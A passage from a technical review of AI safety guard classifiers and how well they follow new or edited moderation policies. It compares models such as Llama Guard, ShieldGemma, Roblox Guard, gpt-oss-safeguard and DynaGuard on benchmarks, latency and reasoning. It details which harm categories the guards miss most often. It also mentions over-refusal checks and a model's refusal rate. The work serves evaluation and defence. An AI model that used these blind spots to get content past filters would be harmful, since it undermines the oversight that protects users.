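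Llama-Guard-3-8B catches an estimated 500 of the roughly 900 unsafe queries in the set and raises about 125 false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no guard training, catches about 750 and raises about 200 false alarms.

### High precision, low recall

Liu and colleagues found that guards tend to have higher precision and lower recall than their base models. On AEGIS2.0, Llama-Guard-3-8B has a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.66, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for its base model. Developers have good reason to want this, since false alarms block ordinary users. Granite-Guardian is an exception on AEGIS2.0, with lower precision and higher recall than its base model.

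On a new policy, a guard that answers "unsafe" only for clear matches to its training categories would mostly be right about what it flags, but it would miss whatever didn't resemble those categories. ShieldGemma-2B is the extreme case, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.48 on FinancialRisk.

If the guards missed harms only because they were too reluctant to answer "unsafe", an operator could fix the problem by lowering the score at which they give that answer. That might work for ShieldGemma-2B and Granite-Guardian, which are still slightly more precise than their base models on FinancialRisk. It looks unlikely to work for the other two large guards. On the same test, Llama-Guard-3-8B has about the same precision as its base model and far lower recall, while ShieldGemma-9B is lower on both. Liu and colleagues report only the guards' final verdicts, so readers can't check this at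 other cut-offs.

On AILuminate, one of the seen test sets, four of the five guards also have lower recall than their base models. Llama-Guard-3-8B has a recall of 0.64, against 0.83 for its base model. Low recall is therefore not specific to unseen policies, though it reduces the guards' performance more there.

### Where the paper's text and tables disagree

Liu and colleagues describe some larger drops in their prose than their tables show. The introduction reports a fall of more than 24 points in F1 between seen and unseen policies, but the largest fall from AEGIS2.0 to FinancialRisk in the table is 19 points, for ShieldGemma-2B. The text gives Llama-Guard-3-8B's fall as 0.76 to 0.62, while the table gives 0.77 to 0.65. The figures in the prose may come from an earlier draft. The tables are more reliable because they are complete and their precision, recall and F1 figures are mostly consistent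 with each other.

The disagreement matters more for the second task, in which a model has to name the category that an unsafe query violates. Liu and colleagues write that the gap between seen and unseen policies is more pronounced on this task. Their two examples are ShieldGemma-9B, whose F1 falls from 0.63 to 0.62, and Llama-Guard-3-8B, whose F1 falls from 0.47 to 0.38 in the text but rises from 0.51 to 0.53 in the table.

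| Guard | Category F1, AEGIS2.0 | Category F1, FinancialRisk | Base model, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Three guards' scores barely change on the unseen policy, two drop clearly, and four of the five beat their base models. This is some of the best evidence in the study that guards use a new category list. Llama-Guard-3-8B answers with a code from whatever list is in its prompt, and it would be unlikely to score 0.53 on eight unfamiliar categories if it ignored their definitions. It struggles with recognizing that a query is unsafe. When it does name a category on FinancialRisk, it is right 74% of the time, against 41% for its base model.

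### Which harms the guards miss

Liu and colleagues also broke down the misses by category. The table gives the percentage of unsafe queries in each category that three guards and one general model failed to flag. It leaves out the categories for private and confidential information, where the guards also missed many unsafe queries.

| Category | Close to an MLCommons hazard? | Llama-Guard-3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B | Granite-Guardian-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
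|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do-Not-Answer* | | | | | |
| False or misleading information | no | 92 | 77 | 75 | 61 |
| Treating the chatbot as a human | no | 78 | 80 | 62 | 46 |
| Hate speech | yes | 74 | 60 | 13 | 9 |
| Adult content | yes | 71 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Illegal activity | yes | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *FinancialRisk* | | | | | |
| Counterfactual Narrative | no | 74 | 41 | 49 | 29 |
| Inappropriate Language | no | 73 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
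| Financial Services Impartiality | partly | 63 | 32 | 74 | 39 |
| Defamation | yes | 47 | 69 | 16 | 0 |
| Financial Services Misconduct | partly | 29 | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Social Media Headline Risk | mostly | 20 | 18 | 5 | 1 |

They conclude that guards struggle most with the categories that differ most from MLCommons. This holds for the categories with the fewest and the most misses. Illegal activity and headline risk (violence, weapons, drugs and other subjects likely to embarrass a firm) are familiar and have few misses, while misleading information and counterfactual narratives are unfamiliar and have many.

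Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with no guard training to overfit, also misses 61% of the misleading-information queries and 39% of those about investment advice, so overfitting may not explain all of the guard models' misses. Some categories are hard to judge from the query alone. For example, a question that treats a chatbot as a person contains nothing harmful, and the risk is in how the chatbot answers.

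Comparing a guard with the general model on the same category better shows how much guard training hurt detection. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, the largest differences are on inappropriate language (the guard missed 73% and the general model 0%), adult content (71% and 0%), hate speech (74% and 9%) and defamation (47% and 0%). Adult content, hate speech and defamation are all on the MLCommons list, so distance from the training taxonomy can't be the main reason for the misses in those three categories. More likely, the guard learned a fairly narrow definition of each harm and kept applying it when the prompt supplied a broader one. Gehrmann and colleagues also suspected that a model's "implicitly learned definition" of a category can make the model harder to adapt.

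False alarms cluster in the financial categories. ShieldGemma-9B raised 146 on FinancialRisk, all under Financial Services Impartiality, where it also missed fewer violations than the other two guards. Granite-Guardian raised 21 false alarms under that category and missed 74% of its violations. Neither guard accurately separates questions about an investment from requests for advice on it.

### What changes along with the policy

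AEGIS2.0 and FinancialRisk differ in their rules, subject matter, labelers and share of unsafe queries, so a fall in F1 from the first to the second can come from any of these. The share of unsafe queries alone has a large effect. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a recall of 0.98 on both sets, but its F1 falls by 18 points, almost as much as the worst guard's, mostly because a smaller share of the FinancialRisk queries are unsafe.

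The earlier financial study partly tests how guards handle new subject matter without new rules. Its Social Media Headline Risk category collects harms that general guards were built to catch, and the researchers counted a detection as correct only if the guard chose the right category. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.34, ShieldGemma 0.55 and AEGIS 0.58. Their developers had reported 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own test sets. Much of the loss can therefore occur without a new category. However, the labels may define the harms differently than the guards do. Gehrmann and colleagues' example of a headline-risk query asks who would win a cage match between two named people, which few general guards would call violence.

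Comparing a guard with a general model on the same queries avoids most of these problems, so the finding that base models do better is more reliable than the finding that guards' performance declines. But the comparison is also imperfect, because the general models received a prompt that listed all the categories together and required a structured answer, while ShieldGemma and Granite-Guardian assessed one category at a time.

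The Llama guards also weren't built from the general models they are paired with. According to Microsoft's model page, Meta built Llama-Guard-3-8B from the pretrained Llama 3.1 model, before the instruction training that produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page describes the same procedure for that guard. These two guards may never have had their supposed base models' skill at following new instructions, in which case guard training didn't remove it. ShieldGemma and Granite-Guardian, which Liu and colleagues describe as fine-tuned from instruction-following models, are fairer comparisons, and their deficits on FinancialRisk range from 3 to 16 points.

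Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on AEGIS2.0 in the conventional way, as a baseline for their own training recipe, APT, and its F1 on FinancialRisk fell from 0.81 to 0.75. This is the cleanest evidence that ordinary guard training can hurt performance on a taxonomy the model was not trained on, because the starting model is known exactly.

One further test set covers medical ethics, and another covers risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. Llama-Guard-3-8B had a recall of 0.68 on the medical set and 0.61 on the regulatory one. Both sets contain only unsafe prompts, and the only general model in the comparison is the 1B model that flags nearly everything, so these figures can't show whether guard training hurt performance.

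### Roblox Guard and its own benchmark

The strongest recent claim similar to Llama Guard's came from Roblox (2025), an online gaming platform, which announced that its guard showed "strong generalization on out-of-domain datasets with unseen taxonomy". Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 384,000 examples. Around 210,000 came from AEGIS, WildGuard's data and BeaverTails, which kept their original categories and labels. Language models generated the other 174,000 from Roblox's policy document.

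The paper names four out-of-domain test sets. None of them clearly contains a new category of harm.

- **SafeRLHF** (F1 of 69.9) is the data of Dai and colleagues, labeled by the method of BeaverTails, which supplied 99,000 of Roblox Guard's training examples.
- **ToxicChat** (79.1) has an unfamiliar writing style, but toxic language is in the training data.
- **XSTest** (86.4) is a check for excessive caution, not for new harms.
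- **HarmBench** (85.7) covers harms such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright. WildGuard's categories include all three.

The results are still useful evidence that the guard copes with unfamiliar sources and formats. The guard beat the six other models in the comparison on ToxicChat and SafeRLHF, but five of them did better on XSTest, and two of those five also did better on HarmBench. It also came last of the seven on OpenAI's moderation set, scoring 70.3 against ShieldGemma's 82.1. That set wasn't in its training data and has its own taxonomy, so it could just as reasonably be counted as out-of-domain as the four sets that Nandwana and colleagues chose.

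Their other test is RobloxGuard-Eval, a new benchmark of 2,872 prompts and replies. Three policy experts labeled each reply, and a label counted when at least two agreed. The paper describes 23 categories, but one is "None", which accounts for 1,980 examples. The other 892 fall under 22 types of violation, some specific to Roblox, such as soliciting donations or directing users to other sites. Many types are too rare to measure. Eight have eight examples or fewer, and intellectual property has only one.

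| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5 |
| Flagging every reply (calculated) | 47 |
| BingoGuard | 25.9 |
| NemoGuard | 23.6 |
| Roblox Guard without the synthetic data | 20.3 |
| WildGuard | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5 |

Roblox Guard was trained on 174,000 examples generated from the same policy that the benchmark tests, so the benchmark does not test it on an unseen policy. Nandwana and colleagues nevertheless write that it does well without task-specific tuning, and they attribute the gap between it and other guards to the others' failure to generalize. The version trained without those examples does face an unseen policy. It was trained on three public datasets with three different taxonomies and scored 20.3, far below a general model with no guard training. Removing the synthetic examples also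 cut the training set by 45%, so some of the drop could come from having less data. But that is unlikely to explain a 59-point drop, since the same change lowered the BeaverTails score by only 2 points.

Llama Guard 3's score of 3.5 implies a recall of about 2%, assuming that its flags are at least as accurate as random ones. Unfamiliar categories can't account for that, because about 60% of the violations fall under headings such as illegal goods, sexual content, terrorism, hate speech and threats, which Llama Guard 3's own list largely covers. Roblox has many young users, so its rules on "romantic and sexual content", for example, are presumably much stricter than Meta's. As with hate speech and adult content in Do-Not-Answer, the guard seems to have kept its own threshold for a familiar harm.

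*RealGuard* (2026) includes an independent rerun of several of these guards. Its Roblox Guard scores are within a point of Roblox's own on HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and WildGuard's replies. On SafeRLHF, however, Llama Guard 3 scored 44.9 in the rerun and the newer Llama Guard 4 scored 43.7. Nandwana and colleagues had obtained 53.7 for Llama Guard 3, about nine points higher on nominally the same benchmark. That gap is wider than the one between Roblox Guard and most of its competitors on that test.

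## Fixed-taxonomy guards and policy-reading guards compared on new policies

Roblox trained its guard on 174,000 examples generated from the company's rules. A platform that rewrites its rules every few weeks can't generate a new training set each time. With a policy-reading guard it shouldn't need to, because the operator edits the policy text and the next verdict should follow the new wording.

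### From policy to verdict

OpenAI released two policy-reading guards, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and Mozilla's documentation page for its software wrapper, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describe how the models judge a text:

1. The operator writes a policy, for example a numbered list of forbidden content with definitions and examples. The wrapper puts it in the system message, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions.
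2. The text to judge follows as the user's message.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and can read the reasoning afterwards.
4. The model gives its verdict. The wrapper asks for a final VIOLATION or SAFE, and if it finds neither, it treats the text as a violation.

gpt-oss-safeguard outputs a verdict without a probability, so an operator who finds it too lenient has to tighten the policy. With Llama Guard, the operator can instead lower the score at which it blocks a message.

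OpenAI built the models on a method from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. To test the open models, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy. The 120b model got 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general gpt-oss models they came from. Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. Guard training helped here, whereas it had hurt most of the fixed-taxonomy guards in the Bloomberg study. But these were OpenAI's own policies, and the company doesn't say whether it trained the models on similar ones.

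DynaGuard, the other main example, was trained on the DynaBench dataset. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined those into 40,000 policies. A language model then wrote a conversation for each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. DynaGuard had to learn to judge all the rules together. Three people relabelled 743 of the harder examples, and their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.85.

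For each example, training minimizes −log P(y | r, x), where x is the conversation, r the rules and y the correct verdict. Because the rules change between examples, the model can't fit the data with a single fixed idea of harm. In a third of the examples, the model also had to produce reasoning t before the verdict, which changes the loss to −log P(t, y | r, x). An operator can therefore have the model reason first or answer immediately. On the DynaBench test, F1 is only 1.3 points lower when the model answers immediately.

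### The cost in time

A guard that writes out its reasoning is slower than one that answers with a word. The table shows timings on four A100 GPUs from Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One, who built a policy-reading guard called AdaGuard. (Feng and colleagues' guard for agent trajectories is a different system with the same name.) The F1 scores are for 20 policy categories that the researchers kept out of AdaGuard's training.

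| Guard | F1 | Seconds per item | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 71.2 | 1.32 | 1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 77.5 | 1.44 | 21 |
| DynaGuard-8B, quick mode | 79.6 | 2.34 | 58 |
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning | 79.4 | 6.73 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.12 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6 | 22.12 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 62.97 | 1,600 |
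| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases only | 88.2 | 7.45 | 669 |

Latency depends heavily on the hardware and setup. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) measured about 1.2 seconds per query for gpt-oss-safeguard with reasoning on, a seventh of the lowest figure above. Both studies found a large ratio between the latencies of slow and fast guards.

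Most of the extra time goes into writing the reasoning, so a guard that reads a policy can still be fast if it answers in one word. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that reads the policy, which is the same text at the start of every request, and writes a single token, "allow" or "block". The median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61. *Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a guard that first picks the relevant policy from an editable tree and then judges the action. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average.

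Developers are also trying to speed up the reasoning itself. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports that ARBITER, which generates arguments for both sides before deciding, takes 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a version without reasoning. ARBITER's successor reasons in the model's internal activations and writes text only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that the successor is 11 to 19 times faster than ARBITER when producing the same final output, depending on batch size. Neither guard was built for operator-supplied policies, so it is unclear whether the successor's method would work as well with them.

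### Scores on DynaBench and CoSApien

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tested both kinds of guard on two sets of unfamiliar policies. The DynaBench test set has 543 conversations, each with its own policy. The median policy has 10 rules and the longest has 91, and none of the rules appear in DynaBench's training data. CoSApien comes from *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), a study of chatbots that adapt to written safety rules. It has 200 prompts under five policies for settings such as a game studio, a public prosecutor's office and an Arab book publisher. Jiang and colleagues generated replies to the CoSApien prompts with an older model with weak safety training, and the guards judged those replies.

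The table gives F1 scores on both sets and on two ordinary safety datasets. CSRM, the researchers' own reward model, takes a written policy as input and was trained on conversations paired with altered policies.

| Model | Type | DynaBench | CoSApien | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | fixed taxonomy | 0.131 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.950 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | fixed taxonomy | 0.382 | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.951 |
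| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | general | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.912 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reasoning | general | 0.583 | 0.827 | 0.887 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | general | 0.576 | 0.822 | 0.931 | 0.935 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, high effort | policy-reading | 0.664 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning | policy-reading | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.836 | 0.793 |
| CSRM | policy-reading | 0.758 | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.953 |

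On DynaBench, Llama Guard 3 catches only about 7% or 8% of the violations, assuming at least half of its flags are correct. The general model from the same family scores 60 points higher, even though it has no guard training. On CoSApien, Llama Guard 3 scores slightly higher than both the general model and DynaGuard.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the general model does well on DynaBench because the benchmark's rules resemble ordinary instructions and its conversations less often contain anything unsafe by common-sense standards. The rules include "Never use emojis" and "Thank the customer when signing off." A guard built to detect crime and hate has not learned to flag a reply for containing an emoji, while a general model has had extensive training in following style instructions.

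The CoSApien policies mostly cover violence, discrimination, sexual content and self-harm, but change what is allowed. The game studio's policy allows slurs, blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. The prosecutor's office policy allows discussion of how someone committed a crime. A few rules are new, such as the Arab publisher's ban on alcohol. Many of the replies that break these policies would break most other policies too, so a guard can classify them correctly without reading the policy.

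Other results support this explanation. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports that WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, still scored 0.755 on CoSApien, against 0.822 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the timing table above, WildGuard is only two points behind DynaGuard on the 20 held-out categories. Kazemi Rad and colleagues made those policies by rewriting the harm categories of public safety datasets, so almost any guard would be familiar with the harms, although the policies were new to AdaGuard. Guards can therefore score well on "unseen policies" while ignoring them.

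The general model's lower F1 on CoSApien may also come from a poorly chosen cut-off. Its AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is 0.973, compared with 0.953 for Llama Guard 3. Jiang and colleagues found that general models tend to label too much as unsafe. CSRM also has the highest AUPRC, at 0.987, and the lowest calibration error, which is the typical gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful replies. Its calibration error is 0.076, while every other model in the table has 0.156 or more. When CSRM is trained without the examples in which the researchers added invented categories to the policy, its F1 falls to 0.815 on CoSApien and 0.692 on DynaBench.

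### How far to trust the DynaBench gap

Hoover and colleagues got the 0.131 for Llama Guard 3 by running it with a single custom category called "Policy Violations", described as content that breaks one or more rules of the policy. Meta trained the guard to match text against named harms with definitions, so it might have done better with one category per rule. But ShieldGemma scored 0.382, so the prompt format probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

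The procedures also differed between models. Jiang and colleagues copied the scores that Hoover and colleagues had already published and ran the remaining models through their own pipeline. For long policies, the pipeline picked the 20 most relevant rules by keyword search. It judged each chatbot turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn failed, so a model that flags readily had several chances to flag each conversation.

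F1 rewards over-flagging. Hoover and colleagues wrote both violating and complying conversations for their test scenarios, which suggests that violations make up about half of the set. If so, flagging every conversation would score about 0.67, which is no worse than gpt-oss-safeguard's 0.664 and only 6 to 9 points below the top three models. If the smaller Llama model flags more, that would also help explain why the 70-billion-parameter model scores 15 points below the 8-billion-parameter one. Precision and recall would show whether models are over-flagging, but Jiang and colleagues don't report them for DynaBench. The F1 scores are good evidence that fixed-taxonomy guards miss violations of unfamiliar rules, but weak evidence about which of the other models reads policies best.

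### SafePyramid's three levels

In *SafePyramid* (June 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne criticize DynaBench for testing instruction following more than safety. Their own benchmark covers ten safety areas, including fraud, privacy and defamation. It has 1,000 conversations of about 13 turns each, and the guard has to name every rule the chatbot broke.

Each conversation comes with three versions of its policy:

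- **Level 0** has about 16 independent rules. Some are relevant, and others concern the same topic but don't apply to what happened.
- **Level 1** adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. An exception can excuse a broken rule, and a condition can turn an acceptable reply into a violation.
- **Level 2** rewrites the policy in invented terms that it defines itself, with about 33 rules. A guard can't fall back on what it already knows about fraud or privacy.

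In one conversation, a startup founder asks a chatbot how to store customers' voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. At level 0 the chatbot breaks rules 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17 of a 17-rule policy. A guard that answered 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 15 would miss rule 17 and wrongly add rule 15.

The benchmark's main score, the rule matching rate (RMR), gives partial credit for an answer like this. At a threshold τ, a case counts as a match if the guard misses no more than (1 − τ) times the number of broken rules, rounded down, and wrongly adds no more than that same number. RMR is the average share of matches over τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. With six broken rules, the guard gets half credit because thresholds of 0.9 and 1.0 allow no errors, while 0.7 and 0.8 allow one missed rule and one wrongly added rule. The second score, the rule disagreement rate (RDR), is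 the number of missed and wrongly added rules divided by the number of rules in either the right answer or the guard's. Lower is better, and this answer's RDR is 2 out of 7, or 29%.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten general models and five policy-reading guards. The table gives RMR for some of them, and the last column gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Model | How it received the policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average | Exactly correct |
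|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | whole | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | whole | 73.8 | 51.1 | 31.0 | 52.9 | 35.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | whole | 70.6 | 39.4 | 11.9 | 40.6 | 25.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | whole | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | whole | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | one rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 | 37.1 |
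| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | one rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 | 32.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | one rule at a time | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 | 23.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | one rule at a time | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest average among the models that received the whole policy, though Claude Opus 4.7 has slightly more exactly correct answers. The results are from mid-2026, and most of the developers have since released newer models. The averages also leave out refusals to answer, which an operator would have to count as failures. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the time.

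### What makes the higher levels hard

Part of the fall from level 0 to level 2 comes from the number of rules alone. GPT-5.5 gives an exactly correct answer in 54.0% of level 0 cases, which have 16 rules each. If its errors were independent, it would be judging each rule correctly about 96% of the time. At that accuracy it would get 33% of the 29-rule cases at level 1 and 28% of the 33-rule cases at level 2 exactly right. It actually gets 35.3% and 12.9%. So for GPT-5.5 the exceptions and conditions seem to add little difficulty beyond their number, while the invented terms cause a real drop. Errors are surely not fully independent, and the same calculation for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 38% at level 1 against an actual 30%, so exceptions do add difficulty for some models.

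Zhang and colleagues found that at level 0 models often matched words without checking who had said them, for example treating a claim the chatbot quoted or denied as its own. At level 1 the models tended to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even when the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. At level 2 GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a condition as a broken rule, although the condition was meant for deciding whether another rule had been broken.

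gpt-oss-safeguard has a different problem. It does reasonably well with 16 independent rules and almost completely fails when rules interact, yet its score more than doubles, from 23.6 to 52.4, when it judges one rule at a time. The 120B model then comes within about three points of GPT-5.5, which gains almost nothing from the change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the smaller guards understand individual rules and have trouble combining them.

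Part of the gain comes from the test's design, however. In the one-rule format, the prompt already groups each rule with its exceptions and conditions, which is much of the work at level 1. An operator would have to do that grouping and then make about 16 to 33 calls per conversation instead of one. DynaGuard's very low scores show that splitting the policy isn't enough for every guard, though naming the exact set of broken rules is also a much stricter requirement than giving the pass-or-fail verdict that Hoover and colleagues trained it to give.

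The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models set the labels by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the models over 90% of the time, and the researchers removed the disputed cases. But an expert who disagreed with 2% of the rule labels would match every label in about half of the 33-rule cases, so the highest achievable exact-match score may be well below 100%.

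### Whether written reasoning helps

Sreedhar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, ran the cleanest experiment on this question. They trained the same general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same WildGuardMix data with and without written reasoning, which they took from a much larger model. They tested the results on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets with custom policies. One was CoSApien, and the other covered general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection. (They call this second set "Dynaguard", but it has nothing to do with Hoover and colleagues' guard.)

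| Training | Standard benchmarks, F1 | CoSApien, F1 | Second policy set, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.871 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.876 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| Both modes, used without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.877 |
| Both modes, used with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.870 |

Full reasoning adds 6 points on CoSApien and a point or less elsewhere. The researchers attribute the difference to the second set's overlap with familiar harm taxonomies, whereas CoSApien's policies can contradict what the guard learned in training. Reasoning may help a guard set aside its own idea of violence when the policy allows fight scenes. Repeated runs of the full-reasoning model varied by about 2 points on CoSApien, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Compared with a guard that doesn't reason, a guard with unrestricted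 reasoning took 171% longer to reach a verdict, and one limited to a single sentence of reasoning took 35% longer.

Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning brought little benefit on most of their datasets, which they attribute to the tasks rarely requiring logical or mathematical inference. They see a different pattern on DynaBench, which was written to be logically difficult, but their scores don't show a gain there. All four reasoning models scored below the plain 8B Llama model, though DynaGuard was only 0.3 points behind. Because the comparison is between different models, it gives little evidence about how reasoning affects any one of them.

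Studies that switch reasoning on and off in the same guard mostly find small effects. DynaGuard's F1 changed by 0.2 points on the Capital One policies. gpt-oss-safeguard did no better with medium effort than with low, and its score fell 9 points with high effort, perhaps because very long replies hit a length limit. Fatehkia and colleagues tested guards on four human-labelled policies, covering content for under-13s, respect for vegan diets, cultural norms in the Arab region and limits on medical advice. Reasoning changed gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 by at most 3 points on any of them, with no consistent direction. The exception was NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, which could hardly use these policies without reasoning. With reasoning, its F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.44 on the vegan policy and improved on the other three as well.

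Reasoning helps most on complicated policies. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on SafePyramid at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The higher setting made little difference at level 0 but added 5.5 points of RMR at level 1 and 14.5 points at level 2. Running models inside a coding agent's software, which lets them work through a policy in steps, also helped. On a 900-case subset, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 55.2 to 60.4. These results suggest that an operator with a few plain rules gains little from the extra seconds a reasoning guard takes, while one whose policy has exceptions, unusual definitions or rules that permit what most guards forbid may gain a good deal.

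### Choosing a guard

A fixed-taxonomy guard is the better choice when the harms are standard and traffic is heavy. Llama Guard 3 beats the general model of the same size by 8 points on BeaverTails and 4 points on WildGuardMix, and it answers in a few tokens. Smaller models can be faster still. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters and up to 17 times lower latency than much larger guards. Although it reads descriptions of its labels as part of the input, its nine benchmarks all cover standard harms, so they don't show whether it can apply a new rule.

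A policy-reading guard makes more sense when the rules are the operator's own, change often or have few labelled examples. OpenAI also recommends its policy-reading models for emerging harms and for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, when an explained verdict matters more than speed. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for teenage users, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

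An operator whose rules are unusual but stable can also train a small filter on them. Fatehkia and colleagues turned policies into synthetic examples, had language models score them, and trained a 2-billion-parameter filter on the scored examples. The filter takes about 0.01 seconds per query, which is over 100 times faster than gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Policy | Filter trained on the policy, F1 | gpt-oss-safeguard with reasoning, F1 | DynaGuard-4B with reasoning, F1 |
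|---|---|---|---|
| Content for under-13s | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Respect for vegan diets | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Cultural norms | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Medical advice limits | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The filter scores clearly higher on two of the four policies and 4 to 6 points lower on the others. When a rule changes, though, the operator has to generate new data and retrain it, a step that policy-reading guards avoid.

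Large operators can combine the two kinds of guard. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. The classifiers are tuned to miss as little as possible. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user sees the reply, and OpenAI can still step in afterwards. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. Safety Reasoner also never sees a harm that the fast classifiers miss. To catch a new kind of harm, those classifiers would need to recognize the subject broadly enough to pass the text along, even if they couldn't judge whether it was harmful.

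## Tests that change the policy and keep the content

A good score on an unfamiliar policy, like WildGuard's on CoSApien, doesn't show that a guard based its verdicts on that policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, warns that a model may not adapt its verdicts to a new policy in its prompt.

A policy counterfactual is a better test because it keeps the content the same and edits the policy so that the correct answer changes. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it must be wrong once.

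### One message, three policies

Suppose a forum for amateur football leagues has to moderate this message:

> Your goalkeeper is a useless clown and your whole team should quit.

The forum bans insults, ticket sales and links to betting sites. The table shows how three imaginary guards would judge the message under that policy and under two edited versions of the policy.

| Policy | Correct verdict | Guard with a built-in idea of harm | Guard that matches topics | Guard that applies the rules |
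|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults banned | block | block | block | block |
| Insult rule deleted | allow | block | allow | allow |
| Insults expressly allowed | allow | block | block | allow |

All three guards get the first row right, so a test with only that row can't distinguish them. The first guard fails when the rule is deleted. The second, which blocks any message on a subject the policy mentions, still passes, so a thorough test also needs the version that permits the insult. The "allow" in the middle row assumes that a forum permits whatever it doesn't forbid, which is debatable.

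### Removing the rule that was broken

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports deletion tests on Qwen3-4B (a small general model), the same model with written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B. The scores match the paper's results on a modified version of DynaBench, so the tests probably used that set.

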